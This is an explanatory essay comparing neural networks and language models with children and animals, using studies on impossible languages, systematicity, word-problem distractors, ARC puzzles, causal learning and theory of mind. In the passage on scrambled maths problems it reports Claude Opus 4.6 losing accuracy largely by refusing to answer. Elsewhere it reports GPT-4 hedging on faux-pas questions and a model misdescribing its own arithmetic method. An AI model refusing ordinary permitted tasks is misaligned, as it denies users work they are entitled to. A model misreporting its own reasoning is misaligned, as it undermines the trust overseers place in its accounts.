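A network might have the right preferences and still need far more language than a child. The text that Kallini and colleagues used comes from BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words meant to approximate the language available to a child. It includes conversations with children, film subtitles and simple encyclopaedia articles. By contrast, the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens of text, according to *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Estimates of how much language children hear vary widely, but even at ten million words a year, which is towards the high end, a person would need more than a million years to hear that much.

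Bowers and Mitchell take the difference as further evidence that networks lack the biases that help children learn quickly. They add that a recent attempt to build such biases into a network did not make it much more efficient.

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from 100 million words or fewer. The organisers reported that the 2023 winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words on tests of grammar and basic language understanding. The best entry in 2024 was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. No entry that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models that year. Entries that used more computing power generally scored higher, so part of the improvement came from doing more computation on the same text.

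A network can therefore learn much of English grammar from a child-sized amount of text, and the trillions of extra words probably contribute more to its knowledge of facts and its other skills. Kallini and colleagues did give their networks an advantage by training them on the text ten to twelve times, whereas children rarely hear the same conversation twice. But children have advantages too, because they can see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak.

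The need for so much text is a difference in how networks learn, and it limits what they can do only where data are scarce. Developers have plenty of English to train on, but far fewer recordings of skilled manual work or rare emergencies. In such areas, a network that needs many examples is at a disadvantage unless it can apply what it has learned elsewhere.

### Larger models, and ability without likeness

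Nearly all the experiments on impossible languages used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 120 million adjustable values. Many current models have thousands of times as many. Training a model that large from scratch on each impossible language would be extremely expensive, so Jia and colleagues took larger models already trained on English and trained them further on altered text. The table shows how much higher perplexity was, in percent, on the altered text than on the matching natural version. Llama 3.2 is a family of models from Meta, and the sizes are in billions of adjustable values.

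| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.12) | Llama 3.2 (3) | Qwen2.5 (0.5) | Qwen2.5 (7) | Qwen2.5 (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Counted marker | 32.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages as long as the meaning is recoverable, which supports Chomsky's side of the argument. But the larger models also had an advantage that had little to do with size: they had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. They only had to learn how the altered English differed from ordinary English, much as a person who can read English can learn to read it backwards. Among the Qwen2.5 models, which all had the same amount of earlier training, the gap for the fixed shuffle was no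 smaller at 7 billion parameters than at half a billion. It is still unclear whether a large model with no earlier training on a real language would learn an impossible one just as easily.

The small GPT-2 experiments cannot settle that question, because a preference that matters in a network with few parameters and little training text might disappear in a larger one. They also mostly measure how well a network predicts text rather than how much it can do.

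One study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024), did measure performance on an expert task. Luo, Ramscar and Love trained GPT-2 networks of three sizes on twenty years of neuroscience papers, about 1.3 billion tokens, using normal text for one set and the same text with all its letters in reverse order for another. They then tested the networks on 200 pairs of abstracts. Each pair contained a real abstract and a version with the result changed, for instance from "decreases" to "increases". They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the network's choice.

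The networks trained on reversed text had higher perplexity than those trained on normal text, so Bolhuis and colleagues are wrong to cite this study as evidence that networks do not distinguish reversed English from normal English. The networks trained on reversed text still picked the real abstract at least as often as the others. The largest networks of both kinds did better than the 171 neuroscientists who had taken the same test.

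The networks also had trouble with different questions than the neuroscientists did. Agreement between their difficulty rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.13 for networks trained on normal text and only 0.05 for those trained on reversed text. Reversing the text therefore made the networks' rankings even less like the experts' without making the networks worse at the task. Choosing between two abstracts is only a small part of what neuroscientists do, but networks trained on a language that no human community could speak did better at it than the experts.

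## Experiments comparing people and models on reasoning

Researchers were comparing human and neural-network reasoning long before chatbots existed, and much of that work goes back to a 1988 argument by Fodor and Pylyshyn. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they pointed out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". By contrast, someone who learned a language from a phrase book could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

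They called this connection between abilities systematicity, and held that thought has it as well as language. They explained it by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, combined by the same rules. A neural network learns from how often things occur together, and they saw nothing in that process to guarantee that a network that could represent one thought could also represent the other.

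*Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma this creates for defenders of networks. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are a poor theory of the mind. If they explain it by building symbols and rules inside themselves, they are only another way of running the system that Fodor and Pylyshyn already believed in. But a network that had built such rules could be as capable as any other rule-following system, so the argument limits what networks can do only if they fail to be systematic.

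Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals' minds are systematic too. It would be strange if an animal could learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. If they are right, a network without systematicity lacks something much more basic than a human mind.

### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into an experiment called SCAN. They wrote a small language of 20,910 commands and trained recurrent networks to translate commands into lists of actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They then tested the networks on commands missing from the training data.

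| What was new in the test | Best average score (%) |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8 |
| Commands that need longer lists of actions | 20.8 |
| "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3 |
| "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2 |

In the last test, the networks were trained many times on "jump" alone, and also on "walk twice" and "run twice", yet they almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly. Adding examples that combined "jump" with other words helped only gradually, and a network trained on 32 different combinations got 88.4 per cent of the others right. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

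The "jump" test is harder for the networks than it looks, because an English speaker already knows that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. Lake and Baroni accepted that the networks might have had too little evidence of this. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. But according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks later did better on SCAN but made errors that followed no pattern, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules either.

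Six years later, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) tested people as well. Twenty-five adults learned an invented language from 14 examples. "Dax" meant a red circle and "lug" a blue one, "fep" repeated the colour before it three times, and "kiki" swapped what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red. The adults then interpreted ten new instructions and got 80.7 per cent right. A small transformer that had practised on 100,000 puzzles of this kind, each with its own invented rules, got 82.4 per cent. With similar practice, a transformer got 0.22 per cent of the "jump" commands in SCAN wrong, compared with 99.27 per cent for one with ordinary training.

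So a network can be systematic if its training rewards it for being so. But the likeness to people was partly built in, because the researchers included typical human mistakes in the training data at roughly the rate people make them. The method also failed on every SCAN command that needed a longer list of actions than those in training. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a separate team also found that networks that had practised on many tasks could handle new combinations, in this case of colours and animals. Like people, these networks learned better when related examples came in a block.

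Language models overcame the length problem with a different method. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples, some of which broke a long command into shorter ones. The model then solved at least 99 per cent of SCAN, including the long commands.

Large models can also fail to recall a fact when asked for it in reverse. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Models have little trouble with either direction when the fact is in the conversation, so the weakness is in how training stores facts. People have a milder version of this weakness. For example, they find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards.

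### Word problems with one sentence too many

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from Apple, tested a more familiar kind of reasoning in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 school word problems from a standard collection and generated new versions with different names and numbers. They also made versions with an irrelevant remark. In the best-known one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. Size doesn't affect how many kiwis he has, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

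| Model | Without the remark (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (small, open) | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models do not really reason but imitate solution steps from their training data, where problems usually require every number they give. Their evidence from changing names and numbers is weak. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained some of the remaining change. But this reanalysis did not cover the addition of irrelevant remarks, and a fall of 30 points is too large to be sampling error.

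Another weakness of the study is that no people took the test. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 young pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six calculated an answer. Children learn at school that the numbers in a problem are there to be used, and the models may have learned the same thing. Adults might also wonder why anyone would mention the small kiwis if they didn't matter.

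That does not explain some of the errors. One problem gave the current prices of school supplies, mentioned that prices had been 10 per cent lower last year, and asked what the buyer should pay now. The right answer is $291, but o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, took off 10 per cent and answered $261.90.

Small open models still had this weakness in 2026. *DAGGER* (2026), which used word problems in Bangla, reports that reasoning models' accuracy fell by 14 to 20 percentage points when the problems included distracting information. The accuracy of models without reasoning training fell by up to 41 points.

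Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.3, a Meta model that processes its input through 80 layers in sequence. They examined the model's internal state just before it gave an answer. By layer 22, details of the story such as "Janet" and "ducks" had disappeared from that state. By layer 36, the state included a plan of which operations to perform. The numbers entered at layer 40, and the answer formed between that layer and the last.

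The irrelevant remark damaged the plan through a small set of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some of these heads pushed the model towards the wrong plan and others pushed against it. When Qu and Gomes strengthened the heads that pushed against it, the model solved about half of the problems it had failed.

The model has an orderly procedure that a single sentence can disrupt, which fits neither "the model reasons like a person" nor "the model only matches patterns". The stages of this procedure resemble psychologists' accounts of how people solve word problems, but Qu and Gomes started from those accounts, which made them more likely to find similar stages.

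The strongest models of 2026 have a subtler problem with deciding what matters. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 calculated a structure's collapse load to within about 0.02 per cent. But in one set of problems it rejected none of 20 impossible beams, and only five after a clarification. In another set, it rejected most of the impossible beams. This is a real limit on performance, because an engineer who could do the calculation but did not use it to catch the error would be dangerous. The failure is also inconsistent, so it is hard to attribute to a missing ability.

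### Long puzzles and unlikely answers

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study that many sceptics took as decisive. It used puzzles that researchers can make steadily harder, including the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

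Reasoning models beat ordinary language models on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds of model failed every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle barely helped.

Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, replied within days. He pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models had lost marks for failing to solve them. He also argued that the models ran out of room for long answers, and that they did well when he asked for a short program that would print the moves. Lawsen later explained that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but he was right about the impossible puzzles. His argument about room was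 weaker, since 1,023 moves take up perhaps 10,000 tokens and the models could write about 64,000.

A Spanish team led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela reran both puzzles that summer. When the river crossings were solvable, models solved them with more than a hundred pairs of travellers, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs.

Small errors explain much of this. A solver that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish ten discs without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,023 times), and will almost never finish fifteen. People make mistakes too. Gary Marcus, who welcomed the Apple study, admitted that many people would have trouble with eight discs, but said we build computers precisely to be more reliable than that.

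In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts. They had a small OpenAI model choose one move at a time, with several copies voting on each move, and it solved the puzzle with 20 discs in 1,048,575 moves without an error. The Apple result therefore applies to a model that has to write out a long answer in one go, and does not limit what systems can do when they can divide up the work or run a program.

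In 2023, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. One of their tests was a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. The rule is the same in both cases, so this was strong evidence that the model was not simply following it. A year later the team tested o1-preview, which had been trained on reasoning. It did much better but still showed the effect, scoring 92 per cent on the likeliest answers and 47 per cent on the unlikeliest.

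The most similar recent test is more demanding, because models must decode each problem and then solve it. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled problems from an American mathematics competition, for example by spelling every word backwards, and explained how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 per cent of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8, while open models lost up to 54. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, largely because it refused to answer, so its result shows little about its reasoning. Unlikely-looking text no longer stops the best models from solving hard problems. The study did not compare likely answers with unlikely ones, however, so McCoy's effect could still exist in a weaker form.

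### Puzzles made of coloured grids

The computer scientist François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 so that memorised knowledge would help little. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For example, a scattered shape in the left grid might appear complete in the right one. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy, but GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent of them.

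In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles, as the rules allowed. Chollet's organisation released a harder set in March 2025, on which the average person scored about 60 per cent and the models available then scored in the low single figures. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent on the harder set.

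A third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player must work out the goal by trial. People could finish all the games, while the leading models scored below 1 per cent at launch. The scoring penalises players for using more actions than people need, so a model that finished a game inefficiently would get little credit. Those models have since been replaced, and the first two versions went from nearly hopeless to nearly solved within a year or so of reasoning models first attempting them.

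High scores do not show how the models solve the grids. In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked models and people to solve a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles and state the rule they had used. When the grids were in text form, o3 was about as accurate as people. But its rules more often relied on superficial features, such as the numbers that stood for colours, while people described objects and their relations. A rule based on those numbers would fail if someone changed which number stood for which colour.

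### Finding out what makes a machine light up

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, of the University of California, Berkeley, has spent decades studying how children learn about causes. In her experiments, a toy machine lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on top of it. The child has to work out which blocks are blickets.

A 2014 study by Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues shows how much this depends on what the learner expects. Suppose a block does nothing on its own, but the machine lights up when another block is placed on it as well. If one blicket is enough to set off the machine, only the second block is a blicket, but if the machine needs two, both are. The researchers first showed some participants a machine that clearly needed two. Four- and five-year-olds readily applied this rule to new blocks, while adults still tended to assume that one blicket was enough.

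Gopnik's group later compared children with machines. Children aged four to six worked out such rules by playing briefly with an on-screen version. In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik reported that language models struggled to find the right rule even when given descriptions of the relevant trials. They argued that the models are good at passing on what people already know, as libraries and printing are, but poor at discovering anything new about the world.

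The comparison was not quite even, because the children chose what to try and the models read about it. In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues let language models choose their own tests. The models usually found the blickets when one was enough to activate the machine, but did much worse when it needed two. This happened across several families of models, and adults make the same mistake. When the researchers had a model list possible rules and eliminate those that its tests contradicted, the bias shrank considerably.

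The later result weakens the claim that models cannot learn causes by experiment, though four-year-olds still seem more open-minded when they experiment. Adults make the same mistake as the models, which may have learned it from text that adults wrote.

### Right answers by unfamiliar routes

A system can also give correct answers for the wrong reasons. Melanie Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Its diagnoses would have been worse at a clinic that took photographs without rulers.

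The Claude model that added 36 and 59 along two paths at once is a different case, because its method, though unfamiliar, is a real method of addition. Anthropic's researchers found that the component for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in quite different texts, including a list of references where the model had to predict the year of a journal article. That year is the volume number plus the year before the journal began, so the model was using the same arithmetic there, where a memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not have helped.

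The model's false account of carrying the 1 presumably came from the many explanations of addition in its training data. People also give false accounts of how they reached a decision. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position. Asking a model how it reached an answer is therefore a poor way to check its reasoning, though a false explanation does not show that the sum is wrong or that the mind is unlike a human one.

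Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested in 2025 whether accurate prediction requires finding the underlying law. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict where a planet would go next with great accuracy. They then trained it a little further to give the force acting on each planet. According to Newton, that force is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

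where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network that had already worked this out should have found the new task easy. Its forces were badly wrong. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted them, they got a nonsensical one, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. Several large language models also failed to infer the forces from examples, although any of them could have recited Newton's law.

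This is clear evidence that the network's mechanism for predicting orbits did not include the law behind them. The implications for its performance are mixed. Kepler described the orbits of the planets in 1609, nearly eighty years before Newton explained them, well enough to predict where the planets would be. But Newton's law also covers tides, falling apples and spacecraft, and a network that has learned only the shapes of orbits would have to learn each of those separately.

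The failure was also avoidable. In early 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues trained transformers on planetary motion with a few changes to the set-up. One change limited the network to a planet's last few positions, so that it could not simply fit a curve to the whole orbit. The researchers then found the gravitational force represented inside the network. When the network could see more past positions, it had fitted ellipses, as Kepler did.

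## Animal minds as the standard: what machines are said to lack

Most comparisons between minds and machines take people as the standard. Gärdenfors's book *Kan AI tänka?* (2024) also uses animals. He argues that crows, dogs and rats can do things that no program can. If he is right, machines lack something more basic than human thinking, because evolution produced these abilities long before there were people.

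Gärdenfors's account of thinking starts with the body. According to Bergström's review, he describes the brain as a servant of the body's interests. On this view, animals think because they have needs, which programs lack. In Lund University's article about the book, he says that AI has no intentions or feelings, doesn't understand cause and effect, and lacks the judgement to cope with situations outside its training. A two-year-old knows why one person is waving and another is swatting a fly, but he says AI registers only two hand movements. Dogs avoid conflict by looking sheepish when their owners are upset. Rats will give up a reward if the lever that delivers it also shocks another rat.

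The book's conclusions are more modest than this list suggests. Gärdenfors says that whether AI can think has no definite answer, because it depends on what "think" means. According to Bergström, Gärdenfors sees no decisive argument either way on whether AI could match people's general competence, and he thinks nobody has a clear idea of how to build or recognise a superintelligent program. His case is mostly about what machines lack so far, and researchers can test much of it.

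### Degrees of agency

Gärdenfors treats intention as something animals have and programs don't. The psychologist Michael Tomasello of Duke University divides it into degrees. Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, starts from the fact that nature cannot prepare an organism for every situation it might meet. Some organisms therefore work as feedback control systems. They have a goal, choose an action that suits the circumstances, check whether it is working and adjust. He proposes four types, each of which appeared in some ancestor of modern humans:

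| Type of agency | First appeared in | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Acting until the goal is reached |
| Intentional | Early mammals | Imagining possible actions before choosing one |
| Rational | Early apes | Monitoring one's own decisions, and grasping causes |
| Shared | Early humans | Pursuing goals jointly, under common rules |

Feedback control does not require a living body. A thermostat has a crude version of it, and so does a program that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that researchers who want more human-like AI should study this series of designs. The advice would make little sense if only organisms could have them. Because the advice is about making AI human-like, it does not settle whether an agent with a different design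 would achieve less.

Some biologists object to leaving the body out. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* accepts that there are levels of agency but holds that any psychological agent must first be a living organism. It also questions Tomasello's starting point, since many fish and some invertebrates behave in sophisticated ways. If agency requires life, no machine is an agent, however reliably it reaches its goals. As with the self-maintenance of bacteria, we could infer very little from this about what a machine can do.

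### Clever Hans and the opposite mistake

Researchers who study animal behaviour learned long ago to distrust impressive performances. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who did not know the answer and with questioners he could not see. Hans failed both tests. He had been watching his questioners, who unknowingly tensed as he tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number.

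In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it, a rule known as Morgan's canon. Morgan had watched his terrier, Tony, learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony pushed his head through the railings in one place after another until he lifted the latch by accident, and then took weeks to get good at it. A visitor who hadn't seen him learn might have thought that he understood latches.

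The network that judged skin lesions partly by the presence of a ruler was using a cue much as Hans did. But the canon applies to animals too, including the ones on Gärdenfors's list. In 2002 researchers at Oxford reported that a captive New Caledonian crow, Betty, had bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out food. In 2016 others found that wild crows of her species routinely bend plant stems when they make tools, so Betty may have needed less insight than it seemed. The rats may have stopped pressing the lever because another rat's squeals alarmed them. Gärdenfors warns that owners exaggerate what their pets can do, and explains the dog's sheepish look without appealing to a concept of guilt.

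Distrust can also go too far. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes experiments that seemed to show that dogs lack object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward. Later work suggested that the container distracted them, and several other kinds of test now indicate that dogs have object permanence.

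Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz want researchers to study AI in the same way, guarding against both mistakes. They give the example of a language model that gets 100100100 + 999999 wrong. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, so the model does not receive its digits separately. When researchers reduce this problem, models get much better at arithmetic.

Millière and Rathkopf call the mistake of ignoring such obstacles "auxiliary oversight". In one of their cases, people had outperformed language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced.

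A second case, harder to settle, involves puzzles in which a change to one string of letters has to be carried over to another. Language models can solve these puzzles, but they do worse when the alphabet is shuffled. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models have no general grasp of analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run a program. Webb's group may be right that the models do grasp analogy. But for the question of what a machine can get done, their explanation matters only if someone can remove the obstacle in practice. Here a developer can easily do so by letting the model run programs.

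Millière and Rathkopf also warn against including a mind's physical make-up in the definition of an ability. If thinking requires neurons by definition, then silicon computers cannot think, but this follows only from the meaning of the word, and no experiment could test it. Gärdenfors comes close to doing this when he points out that dopamine and oxytocin play a large part in the brain and none in a computer. That is true, and it counts against the idea of the brain as a computer. It would count against the abilities of machines only with a further argument that some task depends on those chemicals.

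### Machines in an animal laboratory

The most direct way to compare machines with animals is to give machines the tests that animals take. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a virtual laboratory for this purpose. The test subject is a ball one unit wide in a square arena 40 units across. It gains points by touching green or yellow spheres, which stand for food, and loses them by touching red ones or taking too long. Researchers can use walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes to rebuild mazes and tool-use tasks from animal laboratories.

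More than 60 programs entered a competition in 2019. Their developers knew which objects might appear but had not seen the tests. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compared 30 of the programs with 52 children aged six to ten on 40 of the tasks. The children earned an average of 61 per cent of the available points and the programs 34 per cent. The two groups did not differ significantly on the easiest tasks, such as going straight to food in an open space. The programs did much worse when they had to go around an obstacle or remember where something was hidden.

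The programs in the study also used shortcuts. Their scores on a simple task changed sharply when the walls, floor and ceiling were an unusual colour, although colour had nothing to do with finding the food. The competition's winner sought out ramps because its developers had rewarded it for moving upwards, so its climbing was not evidence that it had worked out where a ramp led.

Both groups did badly on tool use, so it is a poor test of what machines in particular lack. The same paper mentions earlier research in which children did not reliably bend a wire into a hook without help until they were eight to ten. Gärdenfors says that crows show causal thinking by bending wire. By that test, two-year-olds would lack causal thinking too, although he credits them with it.

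In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Voudouris, Liu and colleagues gave a harder test of object permanence to ten trained programs and 30 children aged four to seven. In one task, food dropped into one of three large cups. In another, it fell into one of up to twelve holes in the floor. In a third, based on experiments with newly hatched chicks, it rolled behind a screen, and sometimes the lights went out before it got there. Each task also had a version in which the food stayed in view.

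The researchers chose the tasks to rule out different tricks. A program that goes to the last place it saw the food can solve the cup and hole tasks, but fails when the lights go out too early. One that always looks behind the biggest wall can often find the food behind the screen, but that rule doesn't help with three identical cups. The researchers also wrote a simple program that approached any food it could see, avoided danger and walked around walls, but had no memory. A subject that understood hidden objects should at least do better than this program.

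| Tasks passed (%) | Cups, in view | Cups, hidden | Holes, in view | Holes, hidden | Screens, in view | Screens, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Simple program without memory | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Best trained program overall | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Random movement | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Hiding the food made little difference to the children. The trained program in the table, which used an algorithm called Dreamer-v3, found the food in 70 per cent of the tasks with shallow holes but only 6 per cent of those with deep ones. It had practised on the shallow holes, so it had learned to go to food it could see, but not that food still exists when it drops out of sight. Its results with the cups are much less informative, because it couldn't get around the arena well enough to show whether it remembered what was there. It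 almost never got the food even when the food was in plain view, and it passed only 18 per cent of the most basic tasks, fewer than a program that moved at random.

These were small programs, trained inside the arena. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three general-purpose language models there: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models received a picture and replied with short commands, such as to turn 90 degrees or go forward ten units. On the 40 tasks that the children had attempted, the models managed some of the easy levels and scored close to zero on most of the later ones. Children did better at every level. Showing the models a worked example made no clear difference overall.

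The set-up put the models at a disadvantage, as Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge. A model saw only one picture after each set of commands, so if it turned halfway round it could miss food it had swept past. It often lined up slightly wrong and overshot. It could send at most 30 sets of commands, whereas a child could steer continuously until time ran out. The results are good evidence that these models could not do the tasks under those conditions, but weaker evidence about whether they understood that hidden things still exist. All three models date from 2024 and have had several successors. Similar tests now exist for programs that generate video. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) includes one in which an object is hidden in a container that then moves, much like the task that misled researchers about dogs.

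### Reading other minds

Gärdenfors says that AI cannot interpret social signals or understand intentions, and that sarcasm is especially difficult for it. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others believe and want. In the standard test, which involves a false belief, someone puts a toy in a box and leaves, someone else moves the toy, and the subject has to say where the first person will look for it.

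In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave language models and people a set of such tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them at recognising irony, so the claim about sarcasm was already doubtful when the book came out. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, where it had to say whether a speaker knew that a remark would hurt, because it tended to answer that it couldn't be sure. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it usually answered correctly, so its caution had hidden the ability.

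*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models may score highly because the classic stories were in their training data. To address this, Michal Kosinski used 40 newly written tasks. Each included control stories in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get every version right to pass. GPT-4 passed 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. But small changes can still make a model fail. Tomer Ullman described a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 predicted that a person looking at it would believe it held chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. That may help explain the error, but plenty of text explains what "transparent" means, and an assistant that overlooks the word will give bad advice.

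In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, the philosopher Justin Tiehen argues that language models cannot have a theory of mind. His reasoning is that a theory of mind is a theory about causes, since beliefs and desires make people act, and that language models cannot learn causal relations. He concludes that they cannot make assertions or promises either. The argument depends on the claim that models cannot learn causal relations, which looks weaker now that models have worked out by their own tests which blocks light up a machine.

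Games are a better test than stories in one respect, because the subject has to use its guesses about another player. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) reported results from two games. In one, the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does better by shirking if the employer doesn't inspect. The subject played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that tracked the employee's choices and took into account what the employee would expect the program to do.

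GPT-5 scored about as well as the 67 people who played. GPT-4.1 shirked almost every time and averaged 18.5 points a round, compared with about 27 for people. When the researchers asked it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average rose to 27.8. A tester who used only the plain instructions would have concluded that it could not play.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors, played against three programs. The simplest did not model the other player, and the most advanced modeled what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three and did best against the most advanced, where people did worst. But GPT-5 could see the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three seconds and had to rely on memory. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having a record of earlier rounds.

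No animal took part in the study, though it cites evidence that dogs, crows and apes can infer what others think, and it follows earlier work on primates in fitting mathematical models to choices. The researchers applied something like Morgan's canon by checking whether a simpler account, in which the player repeats choices that were rewarded, would explain each subject's behaviour. It did not explain GPT-5's choices in the inspection game. A model that takes account of how the opponent will react fitted them much better, but it switched between working and shirking less often than GPT-5 did, so it is an incomplete description of what GPT-5 was doing.

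Chimpanzees have played a version of the inspection game too. In 2014 Christopher Martin and colleagues found that the chimpanzees' choices were closer than people's to the pattern game theory recommends. Doing well at the game is therefore not evidence of a human-like mind in an ape or a machine.

How closely a model's judgements resemble people's can be measured separately. *CogGym* (2026) gives models and people the same experiments and calculates how much of the variation in people's judgements a model's answers account for. In text experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59 per cent, while the judgements of one half of the people accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the other half's. In video experiments, the figures were 43 and 92 per cent. Newer models are closer to people, but this has improved much more slowly than mathematics and coding. Gärdenfors is right,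 then, that AI does not judge everyday situations as people do. But a different judgement is not always worse, and this measure does not show when it is.

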